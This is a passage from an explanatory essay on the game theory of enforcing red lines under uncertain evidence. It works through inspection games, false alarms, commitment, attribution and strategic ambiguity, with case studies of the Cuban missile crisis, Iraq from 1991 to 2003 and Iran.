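With a false alarm rate of 0.4, the target does better by violating even if the enforcer acts on every alarm, so it always violates. Every alarm is then real, and the enforcer acts on all of them. It punishes 60 per cent of violations but prevents none. The target's expected loss is 3, compared with 1.5 when the false alarm rate was 0.2.

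Where the two sides do mix, the solution can be written generally. If B is the enforcer's gain from punishing a violator, L is its loss from punishing a complier, and p and q are the alarm rates, then

v = qL / (pB + qL) and r = G / ((p − q)C).

The formula for v does not include the size of the punishment, C, so doubling C from 10 to 20 leaves violations at 14 per cent, and the enforcer acts on only 37.5 per cent of alarms. A heavier punishment helps when deterrence has failed completely. With the false alarm rate at 0.4, raising C to 20 would reduce violations from 100 to 25 per cent, but raising it further would not reduce them any more. If the heavier punishment is an air strike, the enforcer will probably also lose more by hitting an innocent state. If that loss, L, is 4 instead of 1 in the original example, the violation rate rises from 14 to 40 per cent.

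False alarms also matter more here than they did in the target's simple calculation. If the false alarm rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, violations fall from 14 to about 8 per cent. If the detection rate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 instead, violations fall only to 12.5 per cent. Both changes widen the gap between the two rates equally, but fewer false alarms also make each alarm much stronger evidence of a violation, so the enforcer is willing to act even when violations are rare.

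The example assumes that both governments know all these numbers. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, studied versions in which the inspecting side does not know how the other side values the outcomes. Such doubt can make a threat more credible. Suppose that 20 of every 100 possible targets would violate whatever the risk. In the example, acting on every alarm would then benefit the enforcer, because 12 alarms would be real and 16 false, and the other 80 targets would comply. If only 10 targets in 100 would violate whatever the risk, there would be 6 real alarms and 18 false ones. Acting on all of them would harm the enforcer, so it would ignore some, and a few of the remaining targets would start to violate.

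Another assumption is that the enforcer never punishes without an alarm. If it can, a much worse equilibrium is possible with the same numbers. An enforcer that is certain the target is violating will punish it whatever the evidence shows, and a target that is certain of punishment has nothing to lose by violating, so each government's pessimism proves correct. Since the monitoring system is the same in both equilibria, better sensors would not necessarily get the two sides out of the worse one.

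The enforcer in the example also wants to punish violators. A government may instead find that punishing even a guilty state would do more harm than good, for instance because it could start a war. B is then negative, so the enforcer ignores every alarm and the target violates the red line however good the evidence is. This may help explain why stronger evidence of Syrian sarin attacks in 2013 did not lead to a strike.

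### Committing to act, and removing the gain

An enforcer could do better by committing in advance to act on slightly more than 75 per cent of alarms. The target would then always comply. But every alarm would be false, and in about 15 per cent of all cases the enforcer would punish a target it knew to be innocent. These punishments would lower its payoff by about 0.15 per case on average. Without the commitment, it would face a violation in one case out of seven, so it gains from committing if a violation would lower its payoff by more than about 1.05, as violating a red line against a nuclear weapon almost certainly would.

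Game theorists call this inspector leadership. O'Neill credits the mathematician Michael Maschler with showing its advantages in the 1960s, but doubts that governments can achieve it. He argues that a sensible government would not wreck a useful treaty by punishing a state it believed innocent, unless something forced it to keep its word. His own model therefore leaves out commitment.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, are more optimistic. They suggest that armed forces can announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or that political leaders can authorise commanders in advance to retaliate. Their model concerns cyberattacks, where such delegation already exists to some extent. A president seems less likely to delegate a decision to bomb another country's enrichment plant, especially if the order had to stand even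 when intelligence agencies thought the alarm was probably false. Troops along the border between the two Koreas provide some commitment by acting as a tripwire, but a country cannot station troops inside a rival's laboratory.

An enforcer that can commit to a response in advance may do better by retaliating more often after strong evidence and less often after weak evidence. In one example by Baliga and colleagues, a defender that cannot commit retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and every attacker attacks. A defender that can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, which deters the attackers with less to gain. Because attacks are rarer, weak evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender loses less by ignoring it.

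The target may also be able to commit. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses cases where the target makes the first move, which the enforcer can see and nobody can reverse. If a state openly completes a weapon, its rival no longer doubts that a violation occurred and has to decide whether punishing it is worthwhile.

Denial changes the target's calculation differently, because the target no longer keeps its gain when the enforcer acts. If the response also destroys whatever the violation produced, the condition for complying becomes

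(p − q)C ≥ (1 − p)G.

With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, the left side is still 2, but the right side falls from 3 to 1.2. Deterrence, which had failed before, would now succeed if the enforcer acted on every alarm. If the enforcer could not commit to that, it would act on about 79 per cent of alarms and the target would violate 25 per cent of the time, which is still far better than constant violation.

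Denial without punishment deters poorly. If C is zero and trying costs nothing, the target should keep trying until one attempt escapes notice. Iklé made this objection to measures that only restore the original position. For denial alone to deter in this example, the attempt itself would have to cost the target at least 1.2. A large enrichment plant might easily cost that much, but a few months of laboratory work might not. The calculation also assumes that the enforcer finds and destroys everything, which is least likely for small, dispersed programmes.

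### When better evidence does not help

In 1981 Eugene Rostow, the director of the US arms control agency, said the Reagan administration would seek verification provisions that limited "the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". O'Neill showed why this could be the wrong goal. In his model, an inspected country decides whether to cheat. An observer receives an imperfect reading of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse the country, without knowing how strongly it is tempted to cheat.

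O'Neill compared two tests. The original test gave a guilty reading for 30 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of compliers, and the improved test did so for 76 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliers. He then calculated how both countries would behave in equilibrium.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a guilty reading | 63% | 50% |
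| Probability of cheating after an innocent reading | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

A country that knows about the improved test is much less likely to cheat, so the test prevents most of the cheating. But this also gives the observer more reason to suspect that a guilty reading is an error. An official who compared the two tests by how often an alarm led to a clear answer could easily choose the worse one.

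O'Neill applied similar reasoning to a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979 over the ocean near southern Africa. The flash looked like a nuclear explosion, and some commentators suspected South Africa or Israel. Others objected that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it for a test, but a country trying to hide a test might have chosen it because it seemed so unlikely. O'Neill proved that the objection has some merit in his model. When cheating has greater drawbacks for the cheater, it becomes less likely, and the observer should require stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

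Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found other "paradoxes of information", including that better verification technology will be used less often. Similarly, in the worked example, when the false alarm rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the enforcer needs to act on only 60 per cent of alarms, instead of 75 per cent, to keep the target indifferent.

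In these examples better evidence makes the enforcer less certain or less active, but deterrence still improves. Better evidence can also increase violations, which is more troubling. The simplest example by Baliga and colleagues has one possible attacker. An alarm sounds after 75 per cent of attacks and in 25 per cent of cases without an attack. The defender is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50 per cent sure that an attack occurred, and the attacker would lose three times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an attack. In equilibrium the attacker attacks 25 per cent of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

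The defender then learns to recognise code that only this attacker uses. It finds the code in a quarter of attacks, and in those cases it is certain who attacked. The attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent. The defender now always retaliates when it finds the code, but retaliates after only a third of the other alarms.

The new evidence makes an ordinary alarm a weaker sign of an attack. Before, an alarm was three times as likely after an attack as without one. Now some real attacks produce the code instead, so an alarm without the code is only twice as likely after an attack. The defender will therefore act on ordinary alarms only if attacks are more common, and the code, though conclusive, appears too rarely to deter attacks on its own.

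An enforcer watching for a secret reactor could face the same difficulty. Suppose it used to act on satellite images alone, then began to obtain occasional photographs from inside suspicious buildings. The next time it had only satellite images, officials might ask why there were no photographs, and a government building a reactor could expect them to hesitate.

The problem is most likely when conclusive evidence exists but remains rare. In the example, if the defender found the code in more than a third of attacks, always retaliating in those cases would be enough to deter every attack. An improvement that the attacker doesn't know about cannot weaken deterrence, because the attacker's behaviour stays the same. Finding the code would not harm a defender that could commit to a policy, because the defender could choose to treat the code as an ordinary alarm.

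O'Neill also found a case where a better test leads to more cheating. The improved test raised correct guilty readings only from 44 to 46 per cent but cut false ones from 20 to 10 per cent. Cheating rose from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent because the observer became more cautious to take advantage of the lower false alarm rate. Both countries still preferred the improved test.

This seems to contradict Baliga and colleagues, who prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. The results probably differ because of how much an accusation harms an innocent country. O'Neill set that harm at zero in his first example, and if it was also low in this one, false alarms would do little to discourage compliance. Once the observer in this example has chosen its policy, the better test widens the gap between the rates of correct and false accusations from about 23 to 36 percentage points, so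 it would probably have reduced cheating if accusations led to sanctions or air strikes. Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender never retaliates without an alarm, whereas the observer using the original test sometimes accused the country after an innocent reading.

Having more ways to respond can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a less destructive weapon to the defender's options can encourage attacks, because the defender is tempted to use it when the evidence is doubtful. In their model, adding a more destructive weapon always helps. These results are a reason not to rely on mild sanctions merely because they require less proof. But if the stronger response is so drastic that the enforcer would never use it on uncertain evidence, a milder one that it would use is better than nothing. The model also omits some harms of a more destructive response,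 such as making nuclear retaliation seem normal.

### Uncertainty about who acted

Baliga and colleagues designed their model mainly for cases with several possible attackers. One of them may get an opportunity to attack, and the defender then receives a signal about whether an attack happened and who was responsible. The signal can be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

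Each attacker compares the value of an attack with the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings. For attacker i, an attack is worthwhile if its value exceeds

∑ₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ.

Here πᵢˢ is the probability of signal s if i attacks, π₀ˢ is its probability if nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after that signal. With one attacker and one type of alarm, this is the same comparison as (p − q)C ≥ G, with the attacker's loss from retaliation set to 1.

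Several attackers can also protect one another without cooperating. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more and the others less after any attack. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence took advantage of this in 2018 by using North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame for its attack on computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics.

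Misidentifying an attacker can have serious consequences. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Detecting more attacks can even weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who launched the newly detected ones. In another hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. It can no longer be confident that an apparently Saudi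 attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Iran then becomes less sure about apparently Israeli attacks as well. In the end it never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

With a capability red line, the enforcer usually knows who owns the laboratory or enrichment plant but is unsure whether a violation has taken place. It cannot punish the wrong country for another's work, and the target cannot hide among other suspects. But while a cyberattack often leaves damage that shows something happened, a secret advance in a laboratory may leave none. A false alarm about a capability can therefore concern an event that never took place, and the accused government cannot blame anyone else. For a red line against a single known target, the results about false alarms, rare conclusive evidence and commitment matter more than those about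 mistaken identity.

The two kinds of doubt can occur together. Investigators of the 1979 flash had to ask both whether it was a nuclear explosion and whose it was. A state whose centrifuges break down has to ask whether anyone attacked them and, if so, who. Baliga and colleagues write that while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.

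### From the models to governments

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as inspection games predict. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) applies three-player versions of the game to corruption and tests one of them experimentally. An experimenter can change the false alarm rate while holding the detection rate constant, which nobody can do with a nuclear programme, and can also see who cheated. Experiments are therefore useful for testing the direction of an effect, such as whether people violate more often when innocent players also face punishment.

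The size of an effect is much harder to transfer to states. Experiment participants can learn the error rates from the instructions and practise over many rounds, and they usually play for modest sums. A government may face such a decision once in a decade, with only a rough idea of p and q. Its leaders must deal with allies, rival agencies and voters, and a mistake could start a war. Three-player corruption games also differ from a dispute between one enforcer and one target because two players may be able to collude.

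Real compliance rates are difficult to interpret too. *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. But if 95 of every 100 states would comply without monitoring, a system with no deterrent effect could still appear to work well.

A government decides whether to comply based on what it believes about p and q, so those beliefs matter more than the true values. An enforcer can try to influence those beliefs. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, modelled a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate, and found that in some equilibria these signals deter an attacker. Such signals mainly raise the target's estimate of p, or of C. To lower the target's estimate of q, the enforcer has to reassure it, for instance by specifying which activities are permitted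 and visibly ending sanctions against states that inspectors have cleared.

The target can also influence what the enforcer believes. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model a weaker country that can disrupt the intelligence a stronger one collects about its nuclear work, so the error rates depend partly on what the suspected country does.

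## Ambiguity kept on purpose by either side

The uncertainty discussed so far comes mainly from poor evidence, but governments also create uncertainty deliberately. An enforcer may leave its red line vague or refuse to say how it would respond to a violation. A target with no forbidden weapon may refuse to prove that it has none.

### Precise lines and vague ones

The main argument for a precise line is that the target knows what to avoid. Advocates often cite two wars that seemed to follow from unclear signals. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea out of the American defence perimeter in Asia, and North Korea invaded that June. In July 1990 the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no opinion on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait, and he invaded Kuwait about a week later. Unclear signals may not fully explain either war, since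 North Korea had sought Soviet support for an invasion before Acheson spoke, and captured Iraqi records suggest Saddam already considered the United States hostile.

A vague line appeals to enforcers because the target cannot safely build up to just below it, and because the enforcer does not have to respond to every small violation. People have since made the same argument about red lines for AI. But depending on the punishment, vagueness can either deter a target or encourage it to go further.

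Suppose a target values each kilogram of enriched uranium at 1, can produce at most 120 kg, and would lose 50 if punished. If it knows the line is at 100 kg, it stops there, because producing 120 would leave it with only 70. If it instead believes the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 kg, each kilogram above 80 adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of punishment, an expected loss of 1.25, so it stops at 80. With a punishment of 30, a known line at 100 kg would still stop the target there, but under the uncertain line each extra kilogram adds an expected loss of only 0.75, so the target produces all 120.

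An enforcer can also be clear about what it forbids and vague about how it will respond. The North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member take whatever action it "deems necessary". Altman examined eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and concluded that governments often do best with this combination. Data on economic sanctions partly support this. Between 1971 and 2000, 74 per cent of sanctions threats were specific about the demand, but only 47 per cent were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than those without.

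On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. This capability red line had a fairly clear demand but no stated response. It failed because the Soviet Union had decided on the deployment months earlier and was already shipping the missiles in secret. Soviet officials also exploited the ambiguity of "offensive" by insisting that their weapons in Cuba were defensive.

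Kennedy's statement also clearly warned against an organised Soviet combat force, but the warning did little while the United States could not see how far the Soviet Union had violated it. About 41,000 Soviet troops eventually went to Cuba, far more than American intelligence realised at the time. The Soviet Union later withdrew most of them, but Altman attributes this more to its worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats.

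Leaving the response vague proved more useful. When American aircraft photographed the missiles in mid-October, Kennedy could choose a naval blockade over an air strike without backing down from a specific threat. He was much more precise about a launch, which would have been far easier to verify than a hidden missile. In his address of 22 October, quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, he promised "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba.

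This combination can also fail when the violation is easy to see. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) recounts how the United States repeatedly told Russia not to attack Ukraine, and threatened grave consequences, in the months before the 2022 invasion. Russia understood the demand and invaded anyway.

Nuclear threats are an extreme case of vagueness about consequences. Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that only one was serious. In September 2022, as Russian forces retreated, Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available" to defend its territory. American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, put the chance of nuclear use at up to 50 per cent if Russian lines failed dramatically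 and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt.

Leaders keep such threats vague, according to Perkovich, because they may not know what they would do or may disagree among themselves. An explicit nuclear threat could also be illegal, and failing to carry it out could damage their credibility. But a vague threat can go unnoticed. In 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, and neither government appeared to react. If journalists call every menacing remark a threat and nothing happens, the public may stop taking real threats seriously.

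Perkovich suggests judging how serious a threat is by asking whether it came from the leader who controls the weapons and whether it included a clear demand. He treats secrecy in military movements as a sign of danger, because a government preparing to attack would try to hide them, while one that only wants to frighten its rival needs the rival to notice. His report is more useful for understanding why leaders make vague threats than whether those threats work, since he does not try to measure whether they deter.

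### Reputation for enforcement

An enforcer that is vague about how it will respond can hold back without openly breaking its word. How much this helps depends on whether failing to enforce a red line damages its reputation, which political scientists dispute. Jonathan Mercer argued in the 1990s that when a state backs down, its adversaries usually attribute this to circumstances and not to weak character. Daryl Press studied several twentieth-century crises and concluded that leaders judge a threat mainly by the power and interests behind it, and pay little attention to whether the other state kept its word in the past.

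Later research found more evidence that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Danielle Lupton found that individual leaders acquire their own reputations, so new leaders may not inherit their predecessor's. These findings do not show that every lapse does harm. Russia's interests in Crimea were strong enough to explain its seizure of the peninsula in 2014, though critics partly blamed Obama's failure to strike Syria the year before.

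When evidence is uncertain, observers learn less about an enforcer's resolve when it does not act. Suppose they think an enforcer is equally likely to be firm or timid, and that a firm one punishes 90 per cent of clear violations and a timid one 30 per cent. If the enforcer ignores a clear violation, the probability that it is firm falls from 50 to about 13 per cent. If only half of violations produce evidence good enough to act on, and observers cannot tell which, that probability falls only to about 39 per cent after a violation goes unpunished. An enforcer can therefore let a doubtful case pass with less damage to its reputation, but it will find it harder to earn a reputation for firmness.

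Altman argues that an unpunished violation can even help the enforcer briefly. While the target still fears retaliation, the enforcer can offer restraint in exchange for a concession. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. American officials had planned to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but President Kennedy held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that pressure to respond was growing, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

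The episode is weak evidence for the general claim, because Kennedy had also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Altman acknowledges that the missile concession and American risk-taking contributed to the outcome. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that historians now see that outcome more as a dangerous draw that depended partly on luck than as an American victory.

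### The promise to a target that complies

Kennedy's promise not to invade was an assurance, the counterpart of a threat. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Altman and Powers argued in *When Redlines Fail* against sanctioning Russia in advance. They wanted the United States to make clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it did not.

The earlier calculation of the target's choice supports them, because punishment deters only if it depends on the violation. Suppose an invasion is worth 7 to the attacker, and all available sanctions together would inflict a loss of 10. If the enforcer imposes 4 of that loss beforehand and keeps those sanctions whether or not the attacker invades, the remaining sanctions threaten a loss of only 6, which is too little to deter the invasion.

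Targets often do not believe assurances. In September 1969, after armed clashes on their border, the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport to ease the tension. According to a Chinese scholar whom Perkovich cites, Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet gesture was cover for a surprise attack. Later targets had a further reason for doubt after Libya, where NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi eight years after he agreed to give up his weapons programmes. A leader may also worry that offering relief will look weak.

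### Why an unarmed state might refuse to prove it

A target that distrusts assurances may prefer to keep its rivals uncertain. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power that can secretly try to build advanced weapons and a big power that then decides whether to attack. Inspections are cheap and never wrong, so the small power could prove whether it was armed at any time. The big power may be a dove that sees nothing to gain from attacking an unarmed state, a hawk that attacks either way, or an opportunist that attacks an unarmed state but leaves an armed one alone. The small power does not know which type it faces, and the big power does not know whether the small power's leader is "normal" or "crazy", for instance likely to share weapons with terrorists.

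An unarmed government refuses inspections because proof of its weakness would invite opportunists to attack. An armed government may refuse too, because a big power might take a display of weapons as a sign that the government's leader is dangerous. Since both refuse, a refusal doesn't show whether a government is armed, and some opportunists hold back in case it is. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

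Doubt can also make the small power less likely to build weapons, because weapons help it fight even if hidden but deter attacks only if others know about them. Suppose the small power loses 15 if attacked while unarmed and 5 if attacked while armed. Suppose also that, under full disclosure, the big power attacks an unarmed state with 50 per cent probability and an armed one with 10 per cent. The small power's expected loss is then 7.5 without weapons and 0.5 with them. A weapons programme that succeeds half the time reduces the expected loss by half the difference, 3.5, so the small power builds if the programme costs 2.25.

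If the big power cannot tell whether the state is armed, it is equally likely to attack in either case. If the probability of attack is 45 per cent, the programme saves the state only 2.25 on average, the same as it costs, so the state no longer gains from building and may decide not to.

In the model, even the big power can benefit from doubt about whether the small power is armed, whether the big power is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist, but only when weapons are moderately expensive to build. If they are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from the doubt. If they are cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know. Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a small power that turns out to be armed. Demanding inspections avoids these mistaken attacks but makes the small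 power more likely to arm.

### The suspected bomb builder

Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks because it thinks the target is weak, whereas an enforcer of a capability red line attacks because it thinks the target has, or will soon have, a forbidden weapon. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) studied this second case in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*. The target secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can open its facilities and avoid an attack. Some targets lose little by doing this, but others would rather face an attack than lose standing at home or look weak to their neighbours. If the target stays closed, the enforcer must decide whether to attack using only an imperfect intelligence report of "bomb" or "no bomb".

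In the main example, intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time, and nine targets in ten would lose a lot by opening. The other one in ten open. Of the targets that stay closed, 82 per cent build a bomb. Out of 1,000 closed targets, intelligence would wrongly report "no bomb" for 164 of the 820 that build one and correctly report it for 144 of the 180 that don't. So even after a report of "no bomb", a closed target is more likely than not to have a bomb.

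The enforcer therefore attacks after every report of a bomb and after 37.5 per cent of reports that there is none. A target that has built nothing but stays closed has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, sometimes even after intelligence has correctly reported that it has no bomb.

As in O'Neill's model, an enforcer with very accurate evidence acts more cautiously, because the target has little chance of hiding a bomb and rarely builds one. If accuracy rises to 90 per cent in the same example, closed targets build only about 11 per cent of the time. The enforcer never attacks after a report of no bomb, and an innocent closed target's risk of attack falls to about 10 per cent. But targets that would lose little by opening now stay closed too, because even that loss outweighs the small remaining risk. An enforcer with good intelligence should therefore not treat a refusal to open as proof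 of a bomb.

Doubt can discourage weapons building in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the opportunist attacks targets it thinks are weak. When the enforcer instead attacks targets it thinks are strong, the effect of doubt depends on how accurate the enforcer's intelligence already is. In the bomb builder example, raising accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent increases the rate at which closed targets build from about 63 to 82 per cent, because the enforcer trusts "no bomb" reports more and attacks less often after receiving them. Building becomes rare only when accuracy rises further.

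*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were arming, and finds that ambiguity can be the country's best policy. A later model, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), allows for a target that has no bomb but wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

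### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the standard example in this literature. It had fought Iran for most of the 1980s, and in 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove it out of Kuwait. That April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and its missiles with ranges above 150 km. The embargo on Iraq's oil exports would last until it complied.

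Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. When inspectors proved more persistent than it expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, mostly in the summer of 1991. No inspectors were present and Iraq kept few usable records, so it could not prove how far it had disarmed.

Iraq acknowledged part of its secret destruction of weapons in 1992, but until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The disclosures brought inspectors closer to the truth but also showed how thoroughly Iraq had lied.

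Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that this left Iraq's leaders with no good option. Neither further admissions nor continued denial was likely to end the sanctions. American policy made full disclosure even less attractive, because Saddam could expect American hostility whether he complied or not. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made regime change official American policy, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1* notes.

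Iraq repeatedly blocked or delayed inspections, especially at sites connected with Saddam's security. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors did not return for almost four years, so intelligence agencies lost their best source of current information.

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It judged that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably build one within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find the evidence for a nuclear revival compelling, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Much of the rest of the estimate relied on Iraq's past behaviour and on informants,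 some of whom turned out to be lying.

The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in November 2002, and inspectors returned that month. On 27 January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that Iraq was giving access to sites but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March his assessment was more favourable. Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the range limit, and inspectors had found no stockpiles. Blix said he needed months more to resolve the remaining questions, such as what had happened to old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

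The American government read the same inspections differently. Empty sites could mean that Iraq had destroyed its weapons or moved them, and officials who remembered Iraq's lies in the 1990s thought it more likely that Iraq had moved them. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it soon became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

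The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The American estimate of what Iraq had was therefore badly wrong, but it was reasonable to suspect Saddam's long-term intentions.

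### Bluff or disbelieved compliance

Much of the evidence that Saddam deterred Iran by leaving it unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction comes from interviews with him and his officials after their capture. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account of a meeting at which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When someone suggested removing all doubt, he refused because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

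This testimony deserves some caution, because a defeated leader has reason to present a disaster as a calculated risk. Fear of Iran is not needed to explain Iraq's lies in the early 1990s, when it still had weapons and programmes to hide. It better explains the years from 1998 to 2002, when Saddam kept inspectors out although he had little left for them to find. It poorly explains the last months before the war, when Iraq readmitted inspectors and destroyed missiles that it might have needed against Iran. Iraq's government also publicly denied having forbidden weapons throughout that period, which fits poorly with a bluff.

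Braut-Hegghammer puts less weight on a single strategy and more on principal-agent problems, in which subordinates do not do what their leader wants or do not tell him what they are doing. In this reading of Iraqi sources, officials argued among themselves over what to disclose and what to deny. Outsiders could easily have mistaken this confusion for coordinated deception.

Attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played an intercepted conversation for the Security Council in which one Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell presented it as evidence of a cover-up. American military historians who later studied captured Iraqi records concluded that such orders were probably part of an effort to make sure nothing forbidden remained.

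The evidence suggests that Saddam saw value in leaving Iran somewhat unsure whether he had the weapons, but did not consistently pursue ambiguity. By late 2002 his government was mostly trying to comply, although grudgingly and with gaps it could not fill, and few in Washington would believe it because of its record. The models leave out this history. In them, a target can prove at any time that it has no weapon, but Iraq had destroyed much of its proof along with its weapons.

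Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Iraq resembled their case in which an innocent target is attacked despite an accurate report of "no bomb". The comparison only partly fits, because the inspectors' reports in March 2003 correctly suggested that Iraq had no such weapons, but American intelligence agencies had reported that it did. The war resulted at least as much from a false alarm as from a decision to ignore good evidence.

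Whether better proof would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the American desire to preserve and extend its dominance. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in an article for Duck of Minerva, argue that the main motive was suspicion that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. If they are right, a convincing account of the weapons destroyed in 1991 might have saved Saddam. If the hegemony school is right, disclosure would probably have removed the main public justification for the war but not the reason for it.

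## Using force on uncertain evidence: the case of Iran

Giving Hans Blix the extra time he asked for in Iraq would have carried little risk, because Iraq had no nuclear programme left to stop. If a programme is real, the target may use the delay to move its equipment under a mountain, or to finish a weapon that makes any attack too dangerous. An enforcer has to weigh what it could learn by waiting against the chance that a later strike would fail. Israel and the United States faced this choice over Iran for years before they attacked it in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

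### Waiting or striking

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a capability from maturing, launched when the target is not about to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models the decision to launch one against a rival that can invest in weapons secretly. In the model, if the enforcer can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the rival expects to be attacked as soon as it starts building and so does not start. If the enforcer might miss the investment, the rival may be tempted to build in the hope of finishing a weapon before anyone notices. Knowing this, the enforcer may attack without conclusive evidence.

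Suppose the enforcer would lose 100 if the target got a bomb, and each side would lose 20 in a war that prevented it. The target would gain 30 from a bomb and must give up 2 to try to build one. The enforcer finds evidence of half of all programmes and never finds false evidence. If the enforcer attacked only when it found evidence, the target could expect to gain 3 by building, so it would build. But if the enforcer expected every target to build, it would attack all of them.

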